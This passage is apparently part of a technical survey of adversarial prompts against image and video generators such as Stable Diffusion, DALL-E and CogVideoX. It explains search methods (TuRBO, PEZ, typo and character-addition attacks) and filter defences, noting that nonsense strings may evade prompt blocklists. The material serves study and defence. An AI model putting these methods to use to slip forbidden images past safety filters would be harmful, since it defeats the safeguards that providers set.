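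In an invented vocabulary with two-number embeddings, "river" is at (1, 0) and "wing" is at (0, 1). A proposal of (0.2, 0.9) is 0.22 from "wing" and 1.20 from "river", so it becomes "wing". Moving the proposal to (0.3, 0.8) changes nothing, because "wing" is still nearest. The prompt therefore stays the same until the proposal moves closer to a different token, and then it changes abruptly. The embeddings still help the search because tokens with related uses tend to lie near each other, so it can look for better prompts near a good one.

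The embeddings can come from a different model than the one under attack, but the image experiments used those from the version of CLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.5. These embeddings are public, so any attacker could have used them. The success rates might be lower against a generator whose text encoder is secret.

#### Square Attack

The simpler of the two search methods, Square Attack, came from work on image classifiers. Each round has three steps:

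1. Choose a random tenth of the 3,072 numbers.
2. Make several new candidates by replacing those numbers with random values near the current ones, and leave the rest alone.
3. Turn each candidate into a prompt, generate pictures and compute the loss. If the best candidate beats the current list, keep it. Otherwise keep the current list.

The size of the random changes depends on how much the scores varied in the previous round. The method stores only that variation and the best list so far, so it is as likely to retry a region where fifty candidates have failed as it is to try any other.

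#### Trust-region Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results of all the prompts tried so far. The model predicts the loss at any new point and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program can then choose points that look promising or whose predictions are uncertain.

In 3,072 dimensions, however, almost everything is far from any earlier trial, and an ordinary version of the method would spend its whole budget exploring. Maus and colleagues therefore used a variant called TuRBO, which searches only inside a box, the trust region:

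1. Score 100 random points to get started.
2. Fit the statistical model to all the results.
3. Centre the box on the best point so far, and use the model to choose promising points inside it.
4. Project those points to tokens, generate five pictures for each prompt, and add the scores to the results.
5. After a set number of improvements in a row, double the width of the box. After a set number of failures in a row, halve it.
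6. If the box becomes smaller than a minimum width, start again elsewhere. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The program widens the box and takes larger steps when the search is going well, and searches more closely around the best prompt it has found when progress stalls.

### The results on Stable Diffusion

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the unrestricted and restricted tasks, the program could try up to 5,000 prompts, and it stopped early after 1,000 without progress. Prepending is harder, so its limits were 10,000 and 3,000.

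The targets came from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs with 1,000 labels. Some were single labels, such as "goldfinch" or "violin", and others were broader groups, such as "dog" or "bird", where any label in the group counted. Maus and colleagues measured success in two ways. A prompt has a majority if the classifier's top answer is the target for at least three of the prompt's five pictures. It beats the name if its loss is lower than that of both the target's name and "a picture of a" followed by the name.

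| Task | Targets | TuRBO, majority | Square Attack, majority | TuRBO, beats the name | Square Attack, beats the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 400 single labels | 18.5% | 1.5% | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| Unrestricted | 150 broader groups | 42.0% | 12.7% | 61.3% | 23.3% |
| Restricted | 12 single labels | 58.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% |
| Restricted | 20 broader groups | 60.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
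| Prepending | Single labels | 25.0% | 0.0% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Prepending | Broader groups | 37.3% | 0.0% | Not measured | Not measured |

TuRBO did far better than Square Attack, so it pays to learn from failed prompts. (One figure for Square Attack must be wrong. For the broader groups in the restricted task, the published table has it reaching a majority for 0% of targets but achieving both kinds of success for 10%.)

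Maus and colleagues drew the 32 restricted targets from those that had already reached a majority in the unrestricted task, which is the only reason the restricted task looks easier. If the other targets would also have failed with fewer tokens, TuRBO's success rate would be about 11% across all single labels (0.185 × 0.583) and about 25% for the broader groups. These estimates are loose because the 58.3% comes from 7 of 12 targets, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 85%.

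The unrestricted rates are surprisingly low, given that the program could have submitted the target's name. TuRBO beat the name for 36.8% of single labels but reached both kinds of success for only 10.5%. For about a quarter of the labels, it improved on the name but still didn't get three recognisable pictures out of five, so the name itself must often have done badly.

*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that plain nouns can fail to produce correct pictures. They prompted the same version of Stable Diffusion with 758 ordinary nouns, generated 25 pictures of each, and had another model judge whether the pictures were correct. For 162 of the nouns, the success rate was below 80%. Outperforming a plain noun is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

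The prepending rates are more impressive because the added tokens have to override a clear request for something else. Simonen and colleagues describe familiar concepts in Midjourney prompts as magnets that overshadow unknown ones. On that view, "mountain" should overshadow "turbo lhaff✓". It evidently doesn't always do so in Stable Diffusion, although TuRBO failed in well over half of the attempts even with 10,000 prompts to try.

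The test may overstate how well the prompts work, for two reasons. The classifier that guided the search also judged the outcome, so some of the successes could be pictures that ResNet18 misclassified. This effect is probably small, because the program cannot adjust individual pixels with four tokens, and the published examples do show their targets. Luck is a bigger problem, because a prompt that produces dogs only a fifth of the time will still produce at least three in a set of five about 6% of the time. A program that tries thousands of prompts will find many such sets, so measuring the winning prompt's reliability requires a new batch of pictures.

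### Transfer to DALL-E 2

Maus and colleagues did not test DALL-E 2 systematically because of the cost, but they tried a few prompts. Their research blog, DebugML, reports that the tokens "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken", found by querying Stable Diffusion, also made DALL-E 2 produce planes instead of oceans. None of the four tokens produced planes in DALL-E 2 when submitted separately.

Both generators use CLIP, though in different sizes and ways, so some transfer is plausible. A handful of pictures from one prompt can't show how common transfer is. If it is common, an attacker could search for working prompts on a free model, and a paid service would receive a single odd request instead of thousands.

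### Cost and reliability compared with the DALL-E 2 procedure

The automated search generates five pictures per prompt, so a full run of 5,000 prompts takes 25,000 pictures, or 50,000 under the longer limit for prepending. Maus and colleagues report that a run took 30 to 60 minutes on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and that all their experiments together took about 1,000 hours. Generating 25,000 pictures in an hour would require about seven a second, so many runs probably stopped early. Entering 5,000 prompts into DALL-E 2 by hand, at one a minute, would take 83 hours.

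Daras and Dimakis's procedure and Millière's, which requires little more than a few dictionaries, both took far fewer resources per attempt than TuRBO. Neither has a reported failure rate, so we can't calculate the average resources needed to find a working string. We can for TuRBO, but the average should include its failed runs, since it failed on about four in five single labels even with no restrictions.

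The prompts from TuRBO aren't necessarily more reliable than the DALL-E 2 strings. A prompt passes the majority test with only three good pictures out of five, and the DALL-E 2 string for bugs, which worked about half the time, would pass in half of its attempts. TuRBO's advantage is that the attacker chooses the subject beforehand, which Daras and Dimakis could not do.

An automated search, unlike a person, also needs a graded score to measure its progress. Maus and colleagues point out that a plain yes or no may not provide enough information to guide the search. A classifier's confidence in "dog" rises gradually as the pictures become more doglike, whereas a filter that only accepts or rejects a prompt doesn't show how close the attempt came.

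### Black-box search since 2023

Later programs need far fewer queries because they use models already trained on language and pictures. *Automated Black-box Prompt Engineering for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (He, Robey and colleagues, 2024) adapts an idea from attacks on chatbots, in which one language model writes prompts to use against another. Its system, PRISM, gives a reference picture to a vision-language model, which can process both images and text. The model writes a prompt, the generator draws it, and a second copy of the model scores how similar the two pictures are. The first copy then uses the score to revise the prompt. The main search takes 30 or 40 prompts with one picture each, while TuRBO takes thousands of prompts.

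PRISM has a harmless purpose, which is to find a prompt that reproduces a given picture or object. Its prompts are readable, which seems to help them work on other models. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, they recreated pictures about as well as the nonsense prompts from a gradient-based method, with CLIP similarities of 0.749 and 0.746. The readable prompts scored 0.741 on DALL-E 2 and 0.767 on DALL-E 3, while the nonsense prompts scored 0.616 and 0.635. Generators respond to ordinary words in roughly the same way, but a string of odd tokens may exploit a quirk of one generator.

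Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEvolver*, applied the approach to a newer generator, FLUX.2-klein. Their program keeps ten prompts, has a vision-language model with access to the target picture combine and edit them, and retains those whose pictures come closest to the target. It tries 60 prompts per target. Keeping several prompts is meant to stop the search from getting stuck on a mediocre one, and the program recreated pictures better than earlier methods. But Buchnick and colleagues also found that a much simpler approach, having the same model write 60 prompts at once and keeping the best, often matched or beat those earlier methods.

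According to *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), prompts from gradient-free searches are easy to read, but the pictures they produce often differ substantially from the target.

For the study of adversarial prompts, the larger change is in what the search returns. Given a photograph of a dog, PRISM searches for a good description of the dog, and a generator that draws a dog from that description is working as intended. An attacker would have to add a rule forbidding words related to dogs, like the rule in the restricted task. A vision-language model could probably follow such a rule with far fewer attempts than TuRBO by using associations that a person might also think of, but it would be less likely to produce a prompt like "turbo lhaff✓".

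Another way to save queries is to search without generating pictures. *CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) sent each candidate prompt only to Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, a public version of CLIP. The program changes three characters of a prompt, adds three more at the end, and looks for the combination whose embedding is least similar to the original's. For prompts of the form "A photo of" followed by an ImageNet label, the average similarity fell from 1 to 0.185. A score for how well the pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.279 to 0.149.

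Xia and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but the attacker needs the encoder, which a closed service wouldn't provide. The search also only moves the prompt away from its original meaning. It can stop "A photo of a dog" from producing a dog, but the attacker can't choose what appears instead.

An attacker who will accept any wrong picture doesn't need strange characters either. Chen and colleagues continued their search by adding one or two attributes, such as a colour or a movement, to each noun. The program skipped the longer versions of any noun that failed by itself, and a predictor trained on earlier results chose which prompts to try first. Of the 439,467 ordinary combinations it tried on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 247,430 fell below the 80% threshold.

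## Prompts found with gradients and by small edits, from 2023

In their black-box search, Maus and colleagues got one number from each prompt they tried, which measured how well the pictures matched the target. An attacker with the model's weights learns much more from each trial, because the gradient gives a useful direction for changing, all at once, the 3,072 numbers that represent a four-token prompt.

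Access to only the text encoder also helps an attacker, as it did in Xia and colleagues' attack, because the attacker can compare thousands of prompts by their embeddings and submit only the best one to the generator.

An untargeted attack changes an ordinary prompt and succeeds if the model produces any wrong picture. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces a particular result, such as a violin where the user wanted a mountain, so it is usually harder.

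### Gradient search over real tokens

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, tried to find a text prompt that reproduces a given picture. This is difficult because a gradient step turns a token's embedding into a vector that belongs to no token, so nobody can type it. Letting the vectors move freely and swapping in the nearest tokens at the end tends to ruin the prompt. Swapping after every step doesn't work if the steps are small, because the nearest token is still the original one.

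Their method, PEZ, keeps a set of freely moving vectors but computes every gradient at real tokens:

1. Start with the embeddings of a few random tokens, for example eight.
2. Find the real token nearest to each vector.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient for the prompt made of those real tokens.
4. Use that gradient to move the free vectors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then output the nearest real tokens.

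In the invented vocabulary used earlier, "river" is at (1, 0) and "wing" is at (0, 1). Suppose the free vector is at (0.8, 0.3), where "river" is nearest, and the gradient at "river" is (1, −1), so lowering the first number and raising the second would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the vector moves to (0.7, 0.4), then (0.6, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.6). "River" is still nearest after the first two steps, so the prompt stays the same, but after the third step the prompt becomes "wing". If the program had returned to the nearest token after each step, it would have moved from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1) and back indefinitely.

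For pictures, the loss is

loss = 1 − cos(f(P), g(x))

where f(P) is CLIP's embedding of the prompt and g(x) is its embedding of the target picture. The search runs for 3,000 steps and never uses the generator. Wen and colleagues then gave the finished prompts to Stable Diffusion 2, which has the same text encoder as the CLIP model they had searched with. They took 100 target pictures from each of four collections and had a larger CLIP model score how similar the new pictures were to the targets.

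| Method | Tokens | Web images (LAION) | Everyday photographs (MS COCO) | Celebrity portraits (Celeb-A) | AI-generated art (Lexica.art) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| CLIP Interrogator | About 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Free vectors, never replaced by tokens | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

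The tool CLIP Interrogator writes a caption for a picture and adds phrases from a list of over 100,000. PEZ nearly matched its performance with about a tenth as many tokens and no phrase list.

The last row is surprising because the free vectors can take any value the tokens can, and many others. They should be able to match the target's CLIP embedding at least as well, yet Stable Diffusion produced worse pictures from them. Longer prompts had a milder version of the same problem. The loss kept falling as prompts got longer, but the pictures stopped improving at around 16 tokens. A prompt can evidently overfit to CLIP's image encoder, which the generator doesn't use.

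### Why the prompts are often gibberish

The prompts that PEZ finds mix real words with fragments and emojis. One prompt, for a picture of a campfire under a starry sky, contains "milkyway" and "campfire". Wen and colleagues noted that the real words carry much of the information about the picture.

Like the trigger phrases of 2019, the rest is gibberish because nothing in the loss rewards grammar or sense. Very few of the possible eight-token sequences form a phrase in any language, so a search that isn't steered toward phrases will rarely end on one.

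Daras and Dimakis conjectured that their strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, and Wen and colleagues' prompts show that this mechanism can work. A largely meaningless string can have an embedding close to that of a particular picture, and a generator that uses the same encoder will then draw something similar. But Wen and colleagues needed thousands of gradient steps to find their strings, while the bird string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", turned up in a picture by accident. Their result doesn't show how common such strings are among those nobody searched for, or whether the bird string is one of them.

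These prompts are also less like the DALL-E 2 strings than they first appear, because they contain real words. A reader who sees "campfire" can guess part of the picture, and a prompt that reproduces a campfire is hardly an attack.

### Five added characters

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, started from an ordinary prompt and tried to spoil it by adding five characters at the end. They used only the text encoder. If x is the original prompt, x′ the altered one and τ the encoder, the attacker looks for

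the x′ that minimises cos(τ(x), τ(x′))

Suppose the original prompt's embedding is (1, 0), and two possible additions move it to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.28, 0.96). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity equals the dot product. The first addition gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the second gives 1 × 0.28 + 0 × 0.96 = 0.28. The attacker chooses the second because it moves the embedding further from the original. This attack is untargeted because the attacker doesn't specify what the new embedding should mean.

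They tried three search methods. A greedy search picks the characters that lower the similarity most. A genetic algorithm keeps 20 candidates and mutates them over 50 generations. The third method adapts projected gradient descent to tokens. They tested each method on 20 simple prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated ten pictures per prompt, and used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched the original text.

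They also ran what they called a targeted attack, which removes one object without changing the rest of the scene. To remove a young man from "A snake and a young man", they wrote ten sentences ending in "and a young man" and compared each one's embedding with and without those words. They kept only the coordinates that moved in the same direction in all ten pairs, and lowered the similarity along those. This gives the attacker less control than producing a chosen picture would, because the attacker chooses what disappears but not what replaces it.

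| Search method | Untargeted: match with the original prompt | Targeted: match with the object to remove |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| Five random characters | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| Greedy | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| Gradient | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Adding random characters did almost nothing, so the choice of characters matters. The genetic algorithm, which uses no gradients, did better than the gradient search. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but replacing one character can change the embedding a lot. The attacker's main advantage was having the encoder, which made it possible to score many candidates with little compute.

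The effects of these additions can be hard to explain. Adding five characters starting with "E$9" after "A black bicycle against a brick wall" gave pictures that looked related to the robot film *WALL-E*. To test whether "wall" and the added "E" had combined to form the title, Zhuang and colleagues tried adding just "E", adding "WALLE", and changing "wall" to "wall-E". The scores were 0.297, 0.291 and 0.285, close to 0.293 for the original prompt, while the five characters lowered the score to 0.217. Spelling out the title therefore didn't reproduce their effect. The spelling-based explanations of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" need the same kind of test.

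Xia and colleagues later reran the genetic version at a larger scale, with prompts for all 1,000 ImageNet labels and 50 pictures for each. On short prompts, it lowered the match score only from 0.279 to 0.257. On long, descriptive prompts, the score was 0.318 with and without the attack. Xia and colleagues were presenting a rival method and may not have tuned this one carefully, but a weaker effect on long prompts makes sense, because five stray characters are a smaller share of the text.

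### Using the picture to guide the search

In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) used the weights of the whole generator. Their program keeps the main noun in the prompt, changes or adds other words, and checks whether the object it names still appears in the picture.

To use gradients, the program has to treat the choice of a word as something that can change gradually. It gives every word i in the vocabulary a score ωᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

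pᵢ = exp((ωᵢ + gᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((ωⱼ + gⱼ)/T)

This is a softmax with a temperature T and random noise g, which encourages exploration. The program blends all the word embeddings in these proportions and feeds the result to the generator. If two words have scores of 2 and 1 and the noise is zero, a temperature of 1 gives a blend of 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.1, the first word makes up more than 99.99% of the blend, so it is practically a single word. The program can therefore adjust the scores smoothly and still end up with real words.

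A CLIP classifier then labels the picture. The loss is

loss = max(0, h(correct) − h(best wrong label) + κ)

where h is the classifier's score and κ is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when some wrong label beats the correct one by κ. Two further terms favour fluent sentences and sentences close in meaning to the original. After 100 steps, the program samples up to 100 candidate prompts and keeps those whose pictures the classifier gets wrong.

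For short prompts of the form "A photo of a" plus an ImageNet label, the attack succeeded for 91.1% of the 1,000 labels, while random changes succeeded for 79.2%. This suggests that short prompts are so easy to spoil that gradients add little. For long prompts written by ChatGPT, the attack succeeded for 81.2% and random changes for 41.4%. This gap overstates the benefit of using gradients, because the random changes to long prompts were smaller than the attack's, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.94 against 0.84.

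Du and colleagues don't report how often the classifier mislabels pictures from the unaltered prompts, so some of the successes may be ordinary errors by the generator or the classifier. When Xia and colleagues reran the attack, the match between picture and text fell only from 0.279 to 0.269 on short prompts and didn't fall on long ones, though a picture can get the wrong label and still match much of its prompt.

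The more useful result is a set of four patterns among the prompts that worked:

- **One object forms faster than another.** Replacing "peak" with "peafowl" in a description of a mountain gave a peafowl and no mountain. The object whose outline appears earlier in the denoising process tends to take over the picture.
- **Two objects have similar outlines.** "A silver salmon and a feather" gave a feather in the shape of a salmon. Du and colleagues got nearly the same picture by starting with a salmon prompt and switching to a feather prompt a few steps in. Switching to "magician" produced no such mixture.
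- **A word has two meanings.** Adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" turned the animal into a baseball bat.
- **Word order matters.** Rearranging three nouns in a simple list could change which of the objects appeared.

Some of these are clear failures, since someone who asks for a salmon and a feather wants both. But most people who read "a bat and a ball" would also think of baseball, so Stable Diffusion's picture is the sensible one. It counts as a successful attack only because the program still checked for the animal from the original prompt. The success rates therefore include both real errors and cases where the new words changed which picture was correct.

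### Typos and look-alike letters

An attack that imitates ordinary mistakes should avoid this problem, because a typo doesn't change what the writer wants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) considered three kinds of mistake: typos ("rde" for "red", "skky" for "sky"), look-alike characters ("0n" for "on") and sound-alike spellings ("read" for "red").

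The method does not need the model's weights. The program removes each word in turn and measures how much the pictures change, to find the words that matter most. It then makes five random edits to the most important word, keeps the one that changes the pictures most, and moves on to the next word if necessary. The more successful of two measures of change was a t-test that compares how well two sets of pictures match the original text.

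They attacked Stable Diffusion with 100 prompts from each of four collections, and three people judged how well the pictures fitted the original text. The table gives the lowest and highest average across the collections.

| Kind of edit | Characters changed | Prompts tried per attack | Success according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 2.1 to 3.0 | 15 to 21 | 77% to 84% |
| Look-alike characters | 1.8 to 2.4 | 15 to 21 | 77% to 85% |
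| Sound-alike spellings | 5.0 to 5.9 | 16 to 20 | 76% to 86% |

The scoring slightly inflates the attack's success rate because it leaves out prompts where the edit clearly improved the pictures. If 80 prompts gave worse pictures, 5 better and 15 unchanged, the rate would be 80 out of 95, or 84%, instead of 80%. Still, people confirmed most of the failures, which is better evidence than a classifier's label.

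These rates don't measure how often a user's own typos will spoil a picture, because the program picks the most important word and the most damaging of several edits. Random typos did much less harm. *ProTIP* (2024) notes that earlier work looked for the worst case, and instead estimates the probability that a random error will cause a failure.

Typos can also change a prompt's meaning. The intended meaning of "a read ball" is obvious, but an edit can also turn a key word into a different word or something unrecognisable. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) raises this objection and questions whether the picture should stay the same when the keywords change. The more badly a word is damaged, the closer the prompt comes to gibberish, for which there may be no agreed correct picture.

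### Is the text encoder to blame?

Zhuang and colleagues attributed Stable Diffusion's weakness to CLIP's text encoder. Gao and colleagues tested this claim by comparing edits chosen to change the text embedding with edits chosen to change the picture while keeping the embedding close to the original. For typos in one collection, the picture's match fell by 0.21 points for each point of text similarity lost when they attacked the encoder, and by 0.46 points when they attacked the diffusion process. They concluded that the encoder is not the only weak part. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) likewise attributes the vulnerability to both the encoder and the denoising network.

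A more extreme example comes from Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*. They added one freely optimised vector to "A photo of a cat". The new prompt's CLIP similarity was 0.742 with the original prompt and only 0.546 with "A photo of a car", but the generator always drew a car. (The vector belongs to no real token, so a user couldn't type this prompt.)

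Neither result fully rules out the encoder as a cause. The similarity score compares one vector per prompt, but early Stable Diffusion receives a separate vector for every token. An edit could change some of those vectors a lot while barely changing the overall vector, so the score would not reflect what changed in the encoder. For the same reason, comparing the overall embeddings of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" and "bird" would not fully show how Stable Diffusion handles the string. The comparison would be more informative for DALL-E 2, whose prior uses the overall embedding along with other information from the caption.

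### Ordinary sentences that fail

The car example was a side result for Liu and colleagues, who mainly wanted to find prompts that any reader would understand but the generator would get wrong. Their program, SAGE, extends a phrase such as "A photo of a cat" into a sentence one word at a time. A language model generates candidates for the next word, and SAGE uses gradients to find a vector that makes the cat disappear from the picture while staying close to one of the candidates. It then adds the candidate closest to that vector and repeats the process up to ten times.

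The search needs a classifier to tell whether the cat is in the picture, and classifiers make mistakes. In an early version, only 32.5% of the failures were real, and the rest were pictures of the right object that the classifiers had missed. Adding a classifier trained only on outlines raised the share of real failures to 77.5%. Three people then checked the results.

| Generator | Searches that found a failing prompt | Failed pictures from those prompts |
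|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 59.8% | 67.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, language model without gradients | 6.4% | 29.5% |
| DeepFloyd | 52.1% | 60.4% |
| DeepFloyd, language model without gradients | 3.5% | 18.7% |
| GLIDE | 70.7% | 76.4% |

A search counted as successful if more than 10% of 100 pictures failed. This is a low threshold, but the second column shows that the typical prompt's failure rate was well above it. Gradients made a far bigger difference here than in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment. The figure for GLIDE is less impressive than it looks, because the model draws five objects unreliably. Half of its pictures of those objects were wrong even when the prompt was just "A photo of a" and the object's name.

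"A photo of a cat and fish" usually works in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but when "fighting" replaced "and", 97% of the pictures had no cat. This may be partly because "fighting fish" is also the name of an aquarium fish. The name can't explain why the cat was also missing from 96% of the pictures for "a cat tracking bears" and 66% for "a cat chasing a dog".

DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5 as its text encoder instead of CLIP, handled relationships between words better. It still often failed on the difficult verbs. About a third of its pictures contained every object but in a strange or distorted form, whereas the CLIP-based generators tended to produce a good picture with something missing. A better encoder therefore fixes some errors, but others have to be fixed in the image model.

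These prompts are stronger evidence of a fault than gibberish is, because anyone can tell what the picture should contain. A program found "a cat chasing a dog" by searching for prompts that fail, but a user could type the same words without meaning to attack the model.

### Newer image generators

Nearly all of these results come from versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022, and even Xia and colleagues' attack from November 2025 used version 1.4. Later generators have more text encoders. According to *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), SDXL and FLUX have two each, Stable Diffusion 3 has three and HiDream-I1 has four, and some of these encoders are large language models. A few characters that disrupt one encoder may have little effect on the others.

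The attack can still work on models with more than one encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) adapts it to SDXL by lowering the average similarity across both of its CLIP encoders. Even a one-character edit did noticeably more damage with the usual encoders than with encoders trained to resist such edits.

*MetaLogic* (2025) tests FLUX and DALL-E 3 with 800 pairs of logically equivalent prompts. Both prompts in a pair should produce pictures with the same content. DALL-E 3, a closed service, expands each prompt before drawing it, so its results also depend on its rewriter.

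### Video generators

*T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) adapted the five-character attack to four text-to-video models and compared it with two new attacks. One replaces up to three words with synonyms. The other adds one word to the front of the prompt, chosen by trying 64 candidates. Both are black-box methods, guided by a score from 0 to 100 for how well the video matches the original prompt. Before the attacks, the scores were around 80.

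| Video model | Text encoder | Points lost: five characters | Points lost: synonyms | Points lost: one added word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 3.3 | 24.4 | 25.1 |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 2.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 2.4 | 25.6 | 30.1 |
| HunyuanVideo | Llama | 0.8 | 24.2 | 21.4 |

The five characters changed the text embeddings, but the size of the change barely correlated with the damage to the video. This was true even for ModelScope, which builds on Stable Diffusion and uses CLIP. Attacking only the encoder, which had seemed promising in 2023, hardly works on these models.

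Changing real words worked much better. In CogVideoX, replacing "drinking" with "drink" in a prompt about a panda in a Paris café removed the panda from the video, and putting "diffuser" in front of a prompt about a cyclist removed the cyclist. Li and colleagues also searched for words that stop the motion in a video. One added word cut ModelScope's motion score from 45.2 to 3.4.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older five-character attack, which generates no videos during its search. Both new attacks choose words by the scores of the videos they produce. The added-word attack keeps the word whose video scored lowest. The synonym attack considers replacements whose videos score below a threshold and keeps the one that leaves the prompt most similar to the original. Either attack can therefore select a word whose video scored low by chance, as well as one that does lower scores.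 As with Maus and colleagues' prompts, only a new batch from each selected prompt would show how much of the drop in score is repeatable.

HunyuanVideo rewrites prompts before using them, and Li and colleagues write that this neutralises the words added in attacks on motion. The benefit is smaller in their own figures, where one added word still lowered HunyuanVideo's motion score from 72.1 to 42.2. Time may be a greater obstacle for an attacker. HunyuanVideo can take 50 minutes to make one video at its highest quality, so trying 64 words at that setting would take more than two days.

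## Defences against adversarial prompts

Daras and Dimakis warned in 2022 that gibberish might get past prompt filters. Since then, providers and researchers have built defences for every stage of image generation, from the prompt to the finished picture.

The 2024 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* sorts these defences by whether they aim for robustness or safety. A robust generator still draws the right picture when the prompt is altered, so "a phto of a clock" gives a clock. Safety means that forbidden pictures stay blocked, whatever the prompt looks like. A generator can have one without the other. One that handles typos perfectly but lacks safety defences will draw a forbidden picture from a misspelt request as readily as from a correct one, and five stray characters may still turn a bicycle into a robot in a generator with perfect safety filters.

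### Blocklists

The simplest safety filter is a blocklist, which rejects any prompt containing a forbidden word. It takes almost no computation and stops people who ask openly for something forbidden. It can't stop nonsense strings that nobody has listed yet, and there are practically endless numbers of them. It also rejects harmless uses of the listed words, as probably happened when DALL-E 2 rejected a prompt about a donkey playing tug-of-war with an octopus.

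According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI kept blocklists for DALL-E 3 as one of several layers of defence. A blocklist works well for public figures' names, since each person has only a few, but it can't stop the model from drawing public figures whom the user hasn't named, as an early version of DALL-E 3 occasionally did. OpenAI extended the blocklist and also added a classifier that checks the finished pictures for public figures.

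### Classifiers that use the prompt's embedding

A classifier can judge a prompt by what it is likely to produce rather than by the words it contains. Latent Guard, one of the methods in the 2024 survey, adds a small trainable network on top of CLIP's text encoder. Training pulls the embeddings of forbidden prompts towards those of the forbidden concepts and pushes the embeddings of harmless prompts away. The filter then blocks any prompt whose embedding is within a set distance of a forbidden concept's embedding.

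Suppose the threshold is 0.4, a request for a gory picture lies 0.3 from "violence", and a request for a painting of a historic battle lies 0.5 from it. The filter blocks the gory picture and allows the battle painting. If the provider raises the threshold to 0.6 to catch more disguised requests, the filter also blocks the battle painting.

A filter that checks the text encoder's output should do better than a blocklist against gibberish. If a nonsense string produces violent pictures because the encoder places it near "violence", a filter that uses the same encoder can detect that. The filter may still fail if the string works in some other way, as with Liu and colleagues' altered cat prompt that always produced a car. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that in newer generators the image model does most of the interpretation of the text, so the encoder's output may be a poorer guide to the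 picture.

The embeddings can also be unstable. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) found that trivial edits, such as a change of punctuation, can disproportionately affect which pictures CLIP matches to a text, and lists content moderation among the uses at risk. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports that both filters and modified models had limited success against unfamiliar types of attack.

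Another method from the survey, GuardT2I, was designed to handle ungrammatical prompts. A language model translates the prompt into an ordinary sentence, which a blocklist and a classifier then check. A simple grammar check would take less computation and could catch most of the attacks on safety that the survey covers, since they produce ungrammatical text. But many honest users also write ungrammatical prompts, and some newer attacks produce fluent ones, as *DiSCO* (2026) points out.

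### Rewriting the prompt

In ChatGPT, GPT-4 wrote the prompts that DALL-E 3 received. It expanded vague requests and enforced some of OpenAI's rules, for example by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. This rewriting makes attacks that depend on an exact sequence of characters harder. It can also make the system more robust to misspellings, since a language model will usually recognise "phto" as "photo".

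The drawback is that the user no longer controls the prompt. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning and introduce biases. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to non-human things.

Better rewriting also takes longer. OpenAI scored several set-ups on how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines for describing people. Carefully tuned instructions alone scored 64.0, while adding a second rewriting step with a specially trained GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI initially released the version that scored 64.0, because of the extra delay and complexity. (The scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other.)

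Since March 2025, OpenAI has also offered image generation built into a language model, GPT-4o. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes this image generation as embedded "deep in the architecture" of the model. In such a system, the model that interprets the request is less separate from the one that draws the picture.

### Checking the finished picture

A classifier that checks the finished picture isn't affected by how strange the prompt was, because its input is the picture. If a nonsense string produces a violent scene, the classifier gets the same kind of pixels as it would from the prompt "a violent scene", so the provider doesn't need to know that the string exists or why it works. An attacker who controls only the prompt also can't easily make the tiny pixel changes that fool image classifiers.

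The check can still make ordinary mistakes, and training a good classifier was difficult. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI combined CLIP's image encoder with a small network that scores how sexually suggestive a picture is. It first labelled every training picture from an "unsafe" prompt as unsafe. Many of those pictures were harmless, and the wrong labels made the classifier worse. OpenAI then relabelled the pictures using a Microsoft image-recognition service, after checking 1,024 of them by hand to decide what score should count as unsafe.

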